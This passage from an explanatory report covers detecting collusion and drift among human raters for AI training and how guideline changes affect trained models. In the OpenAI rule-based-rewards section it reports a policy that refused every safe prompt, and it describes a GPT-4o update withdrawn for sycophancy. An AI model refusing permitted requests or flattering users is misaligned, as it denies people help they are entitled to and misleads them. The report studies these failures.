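A developer can join the flagged pairs into a network and look for clusters. In the Porto exams, a quarter of the 200 flagged students appeared in more than one pair, and the test flagged every possible pair within one group of five. If a developer mistakes a group of five for a pair and a trio, the group will still have two votes instead of one in the repaired data.

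The members' history can also suggest a cause. If they all attended the same training session, the trainer may have explained a rule badly. If nearly all of their shared mistakes favour the longer answer, they have probably found the same shortcut.

Account records provide separate evidence of coordination. People rent and sell rating accounts, so one person may control several. A developer can check whether accounts use the same device or payment details, or submit the same answers within seconds of each other. These checks are not conclusive, because raters who share a flat or an office may also share an internet address, and someone with many accounts can use a different phone for each.

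A developer can find leaked gold questions by analyzing the answers to each question instead of testing the raters. If some raters know an answer in advance, more raters get that question right than before, and it no longer separates good raters from weak ones. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016), in *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, combined these signs with a measure of how strongly answers to different questions correlate. In a simulated exam where 10% of the candidates knew 11 of the 80 questions in advance, the method found all 11 and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest.

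### Later work on preference data

Several websites that collect preference votes look for unusual voters. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the leaderboard of the same name, compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. It combines these comparisons into a single measure of how unusual the voter is, and checks that measure at five random points in the first 100 votes so that a manipulator can't plan around the checks. The paper reports only small-scale tests of this method. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific papers, adopted the same method. *3D Arena* (2025), where people compare computer-generated 3D objects, checks each voter against the consensus and flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts.

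These tests look for people who disagree with the crowd, so they can miss colluders, who agree too much with each other.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, come closer to addressing the problem of raters who use the same chatbot. The developer gets a chatbot's answer to each task and groups the tasks by that answer. Within each group, the developer checks whether two raters' answers match more often on the same task than on two different tasks.

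Among tasks on which the chatbot picks answer A, two raters who copy it always choose A. They match on 100% of shared tasks and 100% of different ones, so their score is zero. If the chatbot and two honest raters are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the honest raters match on 62.5% of shared tasks but 53.1% of different ones. The 9.4-point gap comes from information they didn't get from the chatbot.

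Sorting the tasks by which answer is longer should likewise expose raters who pick by length. The multi-task payment rule described earlier couldn't detect them because it worked without any record of the shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues checked their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels with five language models, and simulated the cheating. Their method was the most robust of those they compared when the crowd mixed honest raters with cheats. It is designed to detect raters who copy the chatbot or answer at random on some tasks, and raters who form a judgement and then blend it with the chatbot's are much harder to catch. The developer also has to guess which chatbot the raters are using, because the evidence for the method's main assumption comes from cases where the developer and the raters used the same model.

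### Keeping acquaintances off the same task

Random assignment makes collusion harder. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) describes raters who all receive the same numbered tasks and agree to give one answer to odd-numbered tasks and another to even-numbered ones. If the developer instead sends each task to a few randomly chosen raters, and raters who share one task also have tasks they don't share, they can't easily arrange their answers in advance.

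If five friends work on a project with 1,000 raters and the developer sends each task to three raters at random, two or more of the friends will receive the same task about once in 17,000 tasks. With only 50 raters, this happens about once in 43 tasks. The developer can also separate raters with known links, for example by never giving the same task to two accounts that share an address.

But the same measure removes the data that pair tests need. In the 1,000-rater project, two people who each complete 1,000 tasks would share about two. A developer that wants to test pairs therefore has to give all raters some of the same tasks, preferably in a different order for each person and without visible task numbers, so that raters can't easily match them up.

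### Shared errors without collusion

Two raters can make the same mistakes without ever having been in contact. For the pair with fifteen shared mistakes, 20 of the 100 tasks might have included a deceptive answer, such as one with a convincing but invented citation. If these answers fooled each rater 80% of the time, and each rater got 5% of the other 80 tasks wrong, each would still make 20 mistakes on average, but two raters with no contact would share about 13. Fifteen would then not be unusual, and the one-in-a-billion figure would not apply, because it was calculated as if mistakes fell at random across tasks. A misleading sentence in the guideline would also make shared mistakes more likely on every task it covers.

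In *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, Song, Liu and Zhang (2021) show how much a finding of collusion depends on what a developer expects of honest raters. Their method estimates how often each pair of raters colludes, after allowing for the agreement independent raters would produce. They applied it to data from 39 people who identified two species of bird in 108 photos.

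| Assumption about independent raters | Pairs flagged, out of 741 | Photos identified correctly, ignoring collusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are equally accurate | 446 | 74% |
| Each has their own accuracy | 305 | 58% |
| Each has their own accuracy for each species | 0 | 88% |

Under the last assumption, the method identified the birds best and no sign of collusion remained. Most of the raters in the 446 flagged pairs had probably just confused the same two birds. Song and colleagues also applied their method to the 2014 product ratings, where people had confessed to colluding. With the better assumptions, it identified the colluding groups fairly clearly but also raised some false alarms.

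Language models used as judges often make correlated errors, especially when they share training data or prompts (*JABER*, 2026), even though they can't coordinate in private chats.

In 2014, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues found most of the colluders without an answer key, which suggests that *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) goes too far in claiming that collusion is impossible to detect without knowing the right answers. But they could check their suspects only because people had confessed, and other settings are less favourable to detection. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) simulated academic reviewers who collude to be assigned each other's papers. With 5% of reviewers colluding and a false-alarm rate of 5%, no detector scored above 0.322 on F1, which penalises both missed colluders and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

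### Finding the cause before accusing anyone

A developer can narrow down the cause by giving the suspicious tasks to new raters who follow the same guideline but have had no contact with the group. If the new raters make the same mistakes, the guideline or the answers probably caused them. If they don't, the developer can give the suspected group new tasks at different times, so that nobody can see anyone else's choices. Copying should then stop, while a shared misreading or a habit of picking the longer answer should continue. Raters who use the same chatbot would also continue to agree, but the test by Zhang and colleagues may identify them.

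Messages, submission times and account records can strengthen a case because, like the seating plans in Porto, they don't depend on the answers. A vendor can measure how reliable its tests are by asking a few volunteers to collude. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* used a similar design, in which researchers induced cheating in a real exam and so knew who had cheated.

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues list cancelled payment and exclusion from future work among the possible penalties for raters. At Project Lily's reported pay of more than $50 an hour, losing payment for one 40-hour week would cost a rater over $2,000. Vendors sometimes penalize raters wrongly, as Scale AI did when it "mistakenly banned" some.

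The developer can often repair the data without accusing anyone. For example, it can count a suspicious group of five raters as one until it knows more. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer loses four honest votes, but the raters are unaffected. Dismissing a rater should require much stronger evidence.

### Detecting drift with an anchor set

Tests of agreement between raters can miss a change that affects all of them at once. An anchor set can reveal it because its tasks and reference answers stay the same.

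Suppose a developer puts the same 50 comparisons into its raters' work every month and collects one judgement on each. Over a long period, 90% of the judgements have matched the reference answers, but this month only 78% do. The standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. The 12-point fall is about 2.8 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a result this low would occur about once in 100 checks, so the developer should investigate but can't yet be sure that something has changed.

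The calculation treats 90% as a firmly established average. If that figure came from a single earlier round of 50 judgements, its own uncertainty raises the standard error of the difference to 7.2 points, and the same fall is only 1.7 standard errors. With 200 judgements in each round, the fall would be 3.3 standard errors.

These calculations also assume that the raters' errors are independent. If all 50 anchor judgements came from one team, the true standard error could be well above 4.2 points.

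Agreement can also fall because the guidelines changed, even if the raters are no worse. If a new guideline changes the right answer to six of the 50 comparisons, raters who follow it correctly will match the old reference six fewer times, which accounts for the fall from 90% to 78%. The developer should therefore check which comparisons raters now answer differently. Raters may also come to recognise anchor items that appear every month, so it helps to rotate who sees them.

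### Separating guideline, raters and model outputs

An anchor set holds the answers constant, but in ordinary rating work the guideline, the raters and the model's answers may all change within the same few months. To separate the effects of these changes, a developer can have raters judge old answers under the new guideline and new answers under the old one.

In the bakery-style comparisons described earlier, 70% of raters chose the warm answer in April and 50% in June. The developer takes 400 pairs of answers from each month and randomly assigns its current raters to the April or June guideline. Each group judges pairs from both months. The table shows invented results for the share choosing the warm answer.

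| | April guideline | June guideline |
|---|---|---|
| April answers | 68% | 53% |
| June answers | 65% | 50% |

Switching the guideline lowers the share by 15 points whichever month the answers came from, while switching the answers lowers it by 3 points under either guideline. To see whether the raters have changed, the developer compares the 68% with the 70% recorded in April for the same answers and guideline. The original fall of 20 points therefore breaks down into 15 from the guideline, 3 from the answers and 2 from the raters.

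With 400 independent ratings in each cell, the standard error of a difference between two cells is about 3.5 points. The guideline's effect is clearly larger than that, but the other two effects could be due to chance.

If the model's answers had caused the fall, the two rows would differ while the columns stayed close. If the raters had changed, today's ratings of the April answers under the April guideline would be well below 70%. In that case, the developer could repeat the comparison with only the raters who were on the project in April. If their judgements haven't changed, the project has probably hired people with different tastes.

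The guideline's effect may also depend on which model wrote the answers. If the June guideline lowers the share by 25 points for June answers but has no effect on April answers, the guideline may contain a rule against something that only the newer model does, such as opening every reply with compliments.

Raters who have spent a month learning the June rules may struggle to forget them, so some of the guideline's effect could look like a change in the raters. The developer can check for this by training new raters on only one version each. Reviewers also have to enforce the version each group is using, because if the change came from reviewers' spoken corrections rather than the document, handing out the old document won't bring back the old ratings.

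### An audit for stress in the ratings

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests for one kind of rater drift. They hypothesize that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and keep doing so before offering any advice. The reward model could then learn this preference, and the policy could apply it to users in distress. Their paper doesn't report that the effect occurs.

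The most direct test is to check the ratings for sudden changes around events such as a new rubric, a new model version or a change in a vendor's policy, and for gradual shifts within a work session. Datasets don't record how a rater felt, so analysts use substitutes such as the share of disturbing prompts the rater has seen recently and the time between judgements. The hypothesis that disturbing prompts cause drift becomes more plausible if drift follows exposure to them and remains after analysts allow for topic, model version and rubric changes. If ratings are stable after those adjustments, the hypothesis is less likely to be true. Outsiders can't test this link because they would need companies' private records of individual raters.

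The other part of the audit needs only a model's answers. It uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: trauma, loneliness, neutral factual questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. The researchers then measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how often it does so relative to suggesting a next step. The predicted pattern should be strong on distress prompts and weak on neutral ones, whereas a model that had only learned to be warm would be warmer on all of them.

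Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to pilot these measures on three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, including some from before and after training on preferences. They set in advance how reliable the measures must be and how large a difference must be to count. A positive result would show only that the measures can detect a pattern, not that stressed raters caused it. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in that training, so the pilot can't show how human raters respond to strain.

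## What is known about guideline changes and model behaviour

A change in the ratings, whether from strain or a new guideline, doesn't show that the trained model behaves differently as a result. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of guideline changes using human raters and a language model, even in 2025 or 2026. The existing evidence consists of developers' own accounts and experiments that replace either the language model or the human raters with something simpler.

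### What a decisive study would do

Researchers would randomly assign raters to the old guideline or the new one and have both groups judge the same pairs of answers. They would train a reward model on each group's ratings, then use each reward model to train a copy of the same starting policy, with the same prompts and settings. Judges would then compare the two policies' answers to new prompts without knowing which policy wrote which answer.

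The study would also need a control group, because people don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated the same comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in only 68% of the 75 comparisons. If they had received a new guideline between the two rounds and changed 32% of their choices, the guideline might have had no effect. With so few comparisons, the true rate of repetition could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

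A second group of raters working under the old guideline would show how much ratings differ between groups given the same instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the choice of raters can change safety labels, which is another reason to include this group. The researchers should also repeat each training run, since two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models.

The study should separate the intended and unintended effects of a guideline change, which are easy to confuse. If a developer adds a rule against opening with praise, the intended effect is that the model praises less. If the developer pools the new ratings with old ones, the model may keep some of the old habit, which is unintended. To measure both effects, the researchers need models trained on the old ratings, the new ratings and a mixture of the two. The table shows invented results for training sets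 of equal size.

| Ratings used in training | Answers that open with praise |
|---|---|
| Old guideline | 80% |
| Old guideline, different raters | 77% |
| New guideline | 40% |
| Half from each guideline | 65% |

Here the new guideline lowers the share by 40 points, while two groups following the same guideline differ by only 3. Pooling ratings made under the old and new guidelines reverses 25 of those 40 points. The pooled result doesn't have to fall between the results for the two guidelines, because pooling can produce a ranking that neither guideline supports, as in the painkiller example.

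A new guideline can also have side effects without any pooling, so the researchers should measure some behaviours that it doesn't mention.

Testing whether a guideline change affects ratings, without training a model, takes fairly little data. A study needs about 390 independent ratings under each guideline to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift in raters' choices, and about 1,570 for a 5-point shift. Training a useful reward model takes far more. The training set for InstructGPT's reward model had about 33,000 prompts, and raters ranked between four and nine answers to each.

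### What developers have reported

OpenAI changed the questions it asked InstructGPT's raters during the project. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, raters at first judged whether an output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content.

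OpenAI also had raters use different priorities when training and evaluating InstructGPT. Raters who produced the training data put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other aims, for example when a user asked for something harmful. In the final evaluation, OpenAI asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because this was "what we really care about".

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, its predecessor, 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should rely only on text the user supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But these figures measure the effect of the whole training process. OpenAI didn't report a second model trained on ratings that put truthfulness first, so nobody can tell how much the choice of priorities mattered.

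Another of the project's tests could easily be adapted to compare guideline versions. The researchers split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the excluded raters. A developer could hold out a guideline version instead of a group of raters. If accuracy fell by much more than three percentage points, and the prompts and answers were similar, the reward models would probably be learning different preferences from the two versions.

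OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that unwanted behaviour, such as giving advice on committing crimes or refusing innocent requests, "can arise" when the instructions to raters are underspecified. In one case, an early version of GPT-4 declined to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, and a later version suggested discount shops and duty-free stores.

The GPT-4 Technical Report states that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Clearer instructions to raters may have contributed, but the report doesn't measure their effect. The two models differed in many ways, and OpenAI had also added safety prompts to GPT-4's training and used other models to check whether it refused the right requests.

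*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which raters ranked responses to users who mentioned self-harm. Some raters favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. The paper gives this as an example of raters relying on personal biases when instructions are vague. It doesn't report how many raters favoured these responses, or how often the trained model gave the number.

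In the paper's sample answers, the model that recommended a US hotline had trained on helpfulness ratings that didn't cover unsafe requests, while the model trained on human safety ratings gave no number. One answer from each model is too little evidence for a conclusion, but a model can pick up a US phone number from training data other than human safety ratings.

### A missing instruction and a model that refused everything

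The same paper contains stronger evidence about an incomplete instruction. For each prompt, raters sampled four answers and scored them from one to seven. OpenAI told them to collect a diverse set of answers, but didn't specify how many safe prompts should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts included a refusal that could teach the reward model that refusing them was wrong.

Suppose a dataset has 300 unsafe prompts, each with a good refusal, and 300 safe prompts, of which only 100 have a bad refusal. The reward model is then trained on three good refusals for every bad one, which was the ratio in OpenAI's data. On safe prompts, OpenAI's reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers, and the policy trained on it refused every safe prompt in the test set. The safety ratings that caused this made up 1% of the reward model's data.

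Mu and colleagues addressed the problem without asking the raters to start again. For every safe prompt, they replaced one of the less good answers with a refusal from a list of about 50. The second model no longer refused everything, but its largest version still refused about 15% of safe requests in a human evaluation, compared with about 2% for the model trained only on helpfulness.

This is fairly close to the decisive study, because OpenAI trained models before and after the correction and saw a large difference in behaviour. But the paper presents it as troubleshooting and doesn't establish that nothing else changed between the runs. The correction also changed which answers the reward model was trained on, but not the raters' standards. The raters could have applied the guideline perfectly and still produced a model that refused everything.

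OpenAI also kept revising its instructions while it collected these ratings. Every week, staff reviewed samples of the work, looked for gaps and sent clarifications, including one explaining what "diverse" meant. The paper warns that a developer may have to discard ratings or collect new ones after such corrections, but it doesn't compare a model trained on the early ratings with one trained on the later ones.

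One of the paper's smaller experiments could have helped to fill this gap, but it can't show how stale ratings affect a model. It trained a model on "outdated safety data", and the paper describes that model as too quick to refuse. The detailed results support this description only if the columns for safety and refusals are read in the opposite order from the one that fits the other models. The paper also doesn't explain how the old safety rules differed from the new ones, or test a mixture of old and new ratings.

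There is even less public evidence about how the changes at Apple and Google described earlier affected the models. The leaked documents and workers' accounts concern the instructions, and no public test compares models trained before and after the changes.

### When the feedback changes but the guideline doesn't

A model can also change abruptly for reasons unrelated to raters' guidelines. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's explanation focused on changes to the feedback signals used in training, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and did not cite new instructions to raters as a cause.

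In a simplified example, a developer adds a score based on users' votes to the usual reward score, while every rater follows the same guideline throughout. The blunt bakery answer is 0.3 points ahead on the usual score, and the warm one is 0.8 points ahead on votes. If the votes have a weight of 0.25, the blunt answer leads by 0.1 points overall. If the developer raises the weight to 0.5, the warm answer leads by 0.1. Under Shapira and colleagues' idealised rule, with β at 10 and a policy that initially gives each answer half the time, raising the weight increases the warm answer's share from 27% to 73%.

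If the developer had also issued a new guideline that month, an outsider might easily have blamed the guideline for the flattery. Outsiders can't separate such causes by comparing a commercial model before and after a change unless the developer discloses what else it changed.

### Five layouts for one hate-speech task

The best controlled experiment with human raters used a much simpler model. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the US to judge whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts. All five groups saw the same definitions and examples, and three people in each group judged each of the 3,000 tweets.

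The researchers then trained separate classifiers on each group's judgements. They used BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, and trained each classifier ten times to even out random differences between runs. The table shows the share of judgements that found each kind of language, followed by the classifiers' accuracy on other tweets judged by all five groups. The accuracy measure gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label.

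| Layout | Judged as hate speech | Judged as offensive | Accuracy, hate speech | Accuracy, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 68.1% | 80.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
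| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 69.6% | 79.4% |

Changing the layout alone raised the share of hate speech judgements from 26.8% to 33.5%. The effect on the classifiers was smaller, with accuracy varying by 2.3 percentage points for hate speech and 3 points for offensive language. Classifiers also did no better on judgements from their own layout than on those from other layouts, though they might have if each had learned a distinct standard.

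Two classifiers can be equally accurate but flag different tweets, so Kern and colleagues also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, like kappa. For hate speech, alpha was 0.48 to 0.60 between the groups' majority labels and 0.75 to 0.84 between the classifiers' predictions, probably because the classifiers averaged out some of the raters' noise. Even so, two classifiers trained on the same tweets could disagree about a fair number of new ones.

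It is hard to know how much of that disagreement came from the layouts. The study had only one group of raters for each layout, so the researchers couldn't measure how much two classifiers would differ if their raters had used the same screen. Repeating the training ten times evens out chance in the training process, but not in who judged which tweet. The researchers also couldn't tell which explanation for the layout effects was right. People who saw both questions on one screen may have ticked the first box and moved on, while those who went through all the tweets twice may have grown tired.

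The experiment comes closer to the decisive study than anything the developers reported, because it used random assignment, identical tweets and separately trained models. But it didn't change the written definitions, the part of the task most like a guideline. Changing the definition of hate speech might have a much larger effect than changing the screen. The classifiers also only labelled text, so small differences between them didn't go through the optimisation that can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency.

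### Examples that raters copy

Guidelines usually contain examples, and raters may learn more from them than the guidelines' author intended. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets of questions used to train and test language models. Paid workers had written the questions after seeing a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples shown for a dataset shared one word pattern, such as "How long did", and about 60% of the workers' questions followed the same pattern.

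The workers might have used these patterns anyway, since "How long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To check, the researchers had ten participants write questions for two of the tasks, using instructions with or without samples. With samples, 68% of the questions about duration followed the main pattern, compared with 38% without. For the other task, working out who or what a text refers to, the shares were 32% and 8%. The samples therefore seem to have had an effect, but the survey was tiny, and the paper doesn't explain how the participants were divided between the two versions.

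Parmar and colleagues also trained models only on questions that followed the pattern, then tested them on questions that did and didn't. On the six datasets where they tested both sizes of T5, a Google language model, the smaller version averaged 8.6 points lower (out of 100) on questions without the pattern than on questions with it, and the larger version averaged 4.4 points lower. Training on all the questions reduced these gaps to 5.2 and 1.5 points.

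This doesn't show how the models would have turned out under different instructions, because the researchers sorted existing questions by pattern and didn't collect a second dataset using other samples. Questions without the pattern may also have been harder for unrelated reasons. The workers wrote questions, whereas RLHF raters mostly choose between answers.

A similar effect on comparisons is still plausible. If every example of an excellent answer in a guideline has three short paragraphs, raters may come to prefer that format even where one sentence would do. A developer that replaces the examples but keeps the rules might then change the ratings while believing the guideline is the same. It could test this by giving two groups of raters the same rules with different examples.

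### Changing the rules for AI raters

AI raters make it much easier to study the effects of changing guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure in Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for its Claude models. A language model receives a prompt, two answers and one or more written principles, then picks the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely. Researchers can change a principle and have the same model judge the same answers again, without hiring anyone or worrying that the rater remembers the old version.

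Siththaranjan and colleagues' relabelling experiment, described earlier, used much of this design. But its two instructions had opposite aims, whereas most guideline updates make much smaller changes. The experiment also didn't use its reward models to train a language model.

*C3AI* (2025) trained two versions of the same language model on the same 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data, but under different rules. One version used all 58 principles in an Anthropic constitution, and the other used 15 that a statistical method had selected from them. The paper suggests that such models may do best with specific rules such as "Avoid harmful content" and struggle with abstract ones such as "Benefit humanity".

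This comparison is very close to the right design for studying guideline changes, except that it uses AI feedback instead of human raters. But it cuts 58 principles to 15, while a typical guideline update adds or rewords a line or two. With so many principles removed at once, we can't tell which of them caused a difference between the two models.

Some experiments on AI raters also change several things at once. *AIR* (2025), for example, compares six prompts. With the simplest, the model scores one answer without guidelines, while with the most elaborate it compares two answers, applies detailed guidelines and explains its decision. A difference in results between those two prompts could come from the guidelines, the comparison or the explanation. To isolate the effect of the guidelines, researchers have to compare prompts that are otherwise the same.

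*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) provides a better way to test small changes. It turns Claude's constitution into separate criteria, each with its own score and weight. For example, excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback are two criteria instead of opposite ends of one scale. Researchers could raise the penalty for soft feedback, change nothing else and train a new model. In the bakery example, this would show whether a rule meant to make the model mention the missing rent first also makes it unkind.

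OpenAI's rule-based rewards have a similar structure, and Mu and colleagues did compare different weights. A language model checked each answer for specific features, such as an apology or a judgemental remark, and each result raised or lowered the reward according to its weight. When the researchers kept the same written rules but set the weights by hand instead of fitting them to example rankings, the trained models generally refused more safe requests.

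The choice of AI rater also mattered. Given the same written descriptions, the largest of four models identified the features correctly 94% of the time and the smallest 44%. Policies trained with larger raters refused fewer safe requests. A developer can therefore change its model's behaviour by switching AI raters, without editing any rules.

Changing the number of answers shown to raters can also change which answers a reward model scores higher. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) used GPT-4 to simulate raters choosing between answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher when raters saw two answers per query, but scored GPT-3.5's higher when they saw four.

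A reward model's ranking of answers can reverse without any change in raters' preferences if similar answers split the vote. Suppose 60% of raters prefer warm answers and 40% prefer blunt ones. If raters see one of each, the warm answer wins. If they see three nearly identical warm answers and one blunt one, each warm answer might get 20% of the votes and the blunt one 40%. A reward model that treats vote shares as a measure of quality would then score the blunt answer highest.

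### Why people may respond differently

An AI rater receives the current rule every time it judges an answer. Human raters and their reviewers have to read an update, remember it and stop applying the old version. Suppose a new rule should change the choice on 20% of pairs. An AI rater that applies it perfectly changes all of those choices immediately. If only 60% of human raters have absorbed the update after a week and the rest still apply the old rule, the new rule changes 12% of the group's choices. Training on that week's ratings would then understate the new rule's eventual effect.

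People also disagree about what the words in a guideline mean. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a single AI model gives relatively predictable feedback, while human reviewers interpret the same rule differently because of their backgrounds and circumstances, and may be tired or distracted. A new rule could therefore change an AI rater's feedback more consistently than human reviewers' feedback. The paper suggests that this variety may be useful, since different human interpretations may cover unusual cases that an AI model misses by sticking to the core meaning of a word.

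Vague guidelines can still affect AI raters. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier work on how much discretion human and AI raters have when they decide which answer fits a principle. Mu and colleagues make the same criticism of telling an AI rater to choose the "less harmful" response. If one AI model does all the rating, its interpretation of "harmful" affects every comparison.

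Human raters can also overreact to a guideline update. A short paragraph on sycophancy might make them suspicious of every friendly sentence, especially if a reviewer has recently criticised them for missing sycophancy. They may also change how they judge topics the update doesn't cover. An experiment with AI raters would miss any effect that depends on fear of dismissal, because AI raters have no jobs to lose.

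Researchers could check how well AI raters predict people's reactions to a new guideline without training any models. They could give the same 400 comparisons to human and AI raters, with half of each group's judgements under the old guideline and half under the new one. If the share choosing the warm answer fell from 70% to 45% among AI raters but only from 70% to 60% among people, the AI raters would have overstated the shift by a factor of two and a half. If the two shifts were similar across several updates, a developer could try its next draft on AI raters first and pay people to test only the changes that moved the ratings.
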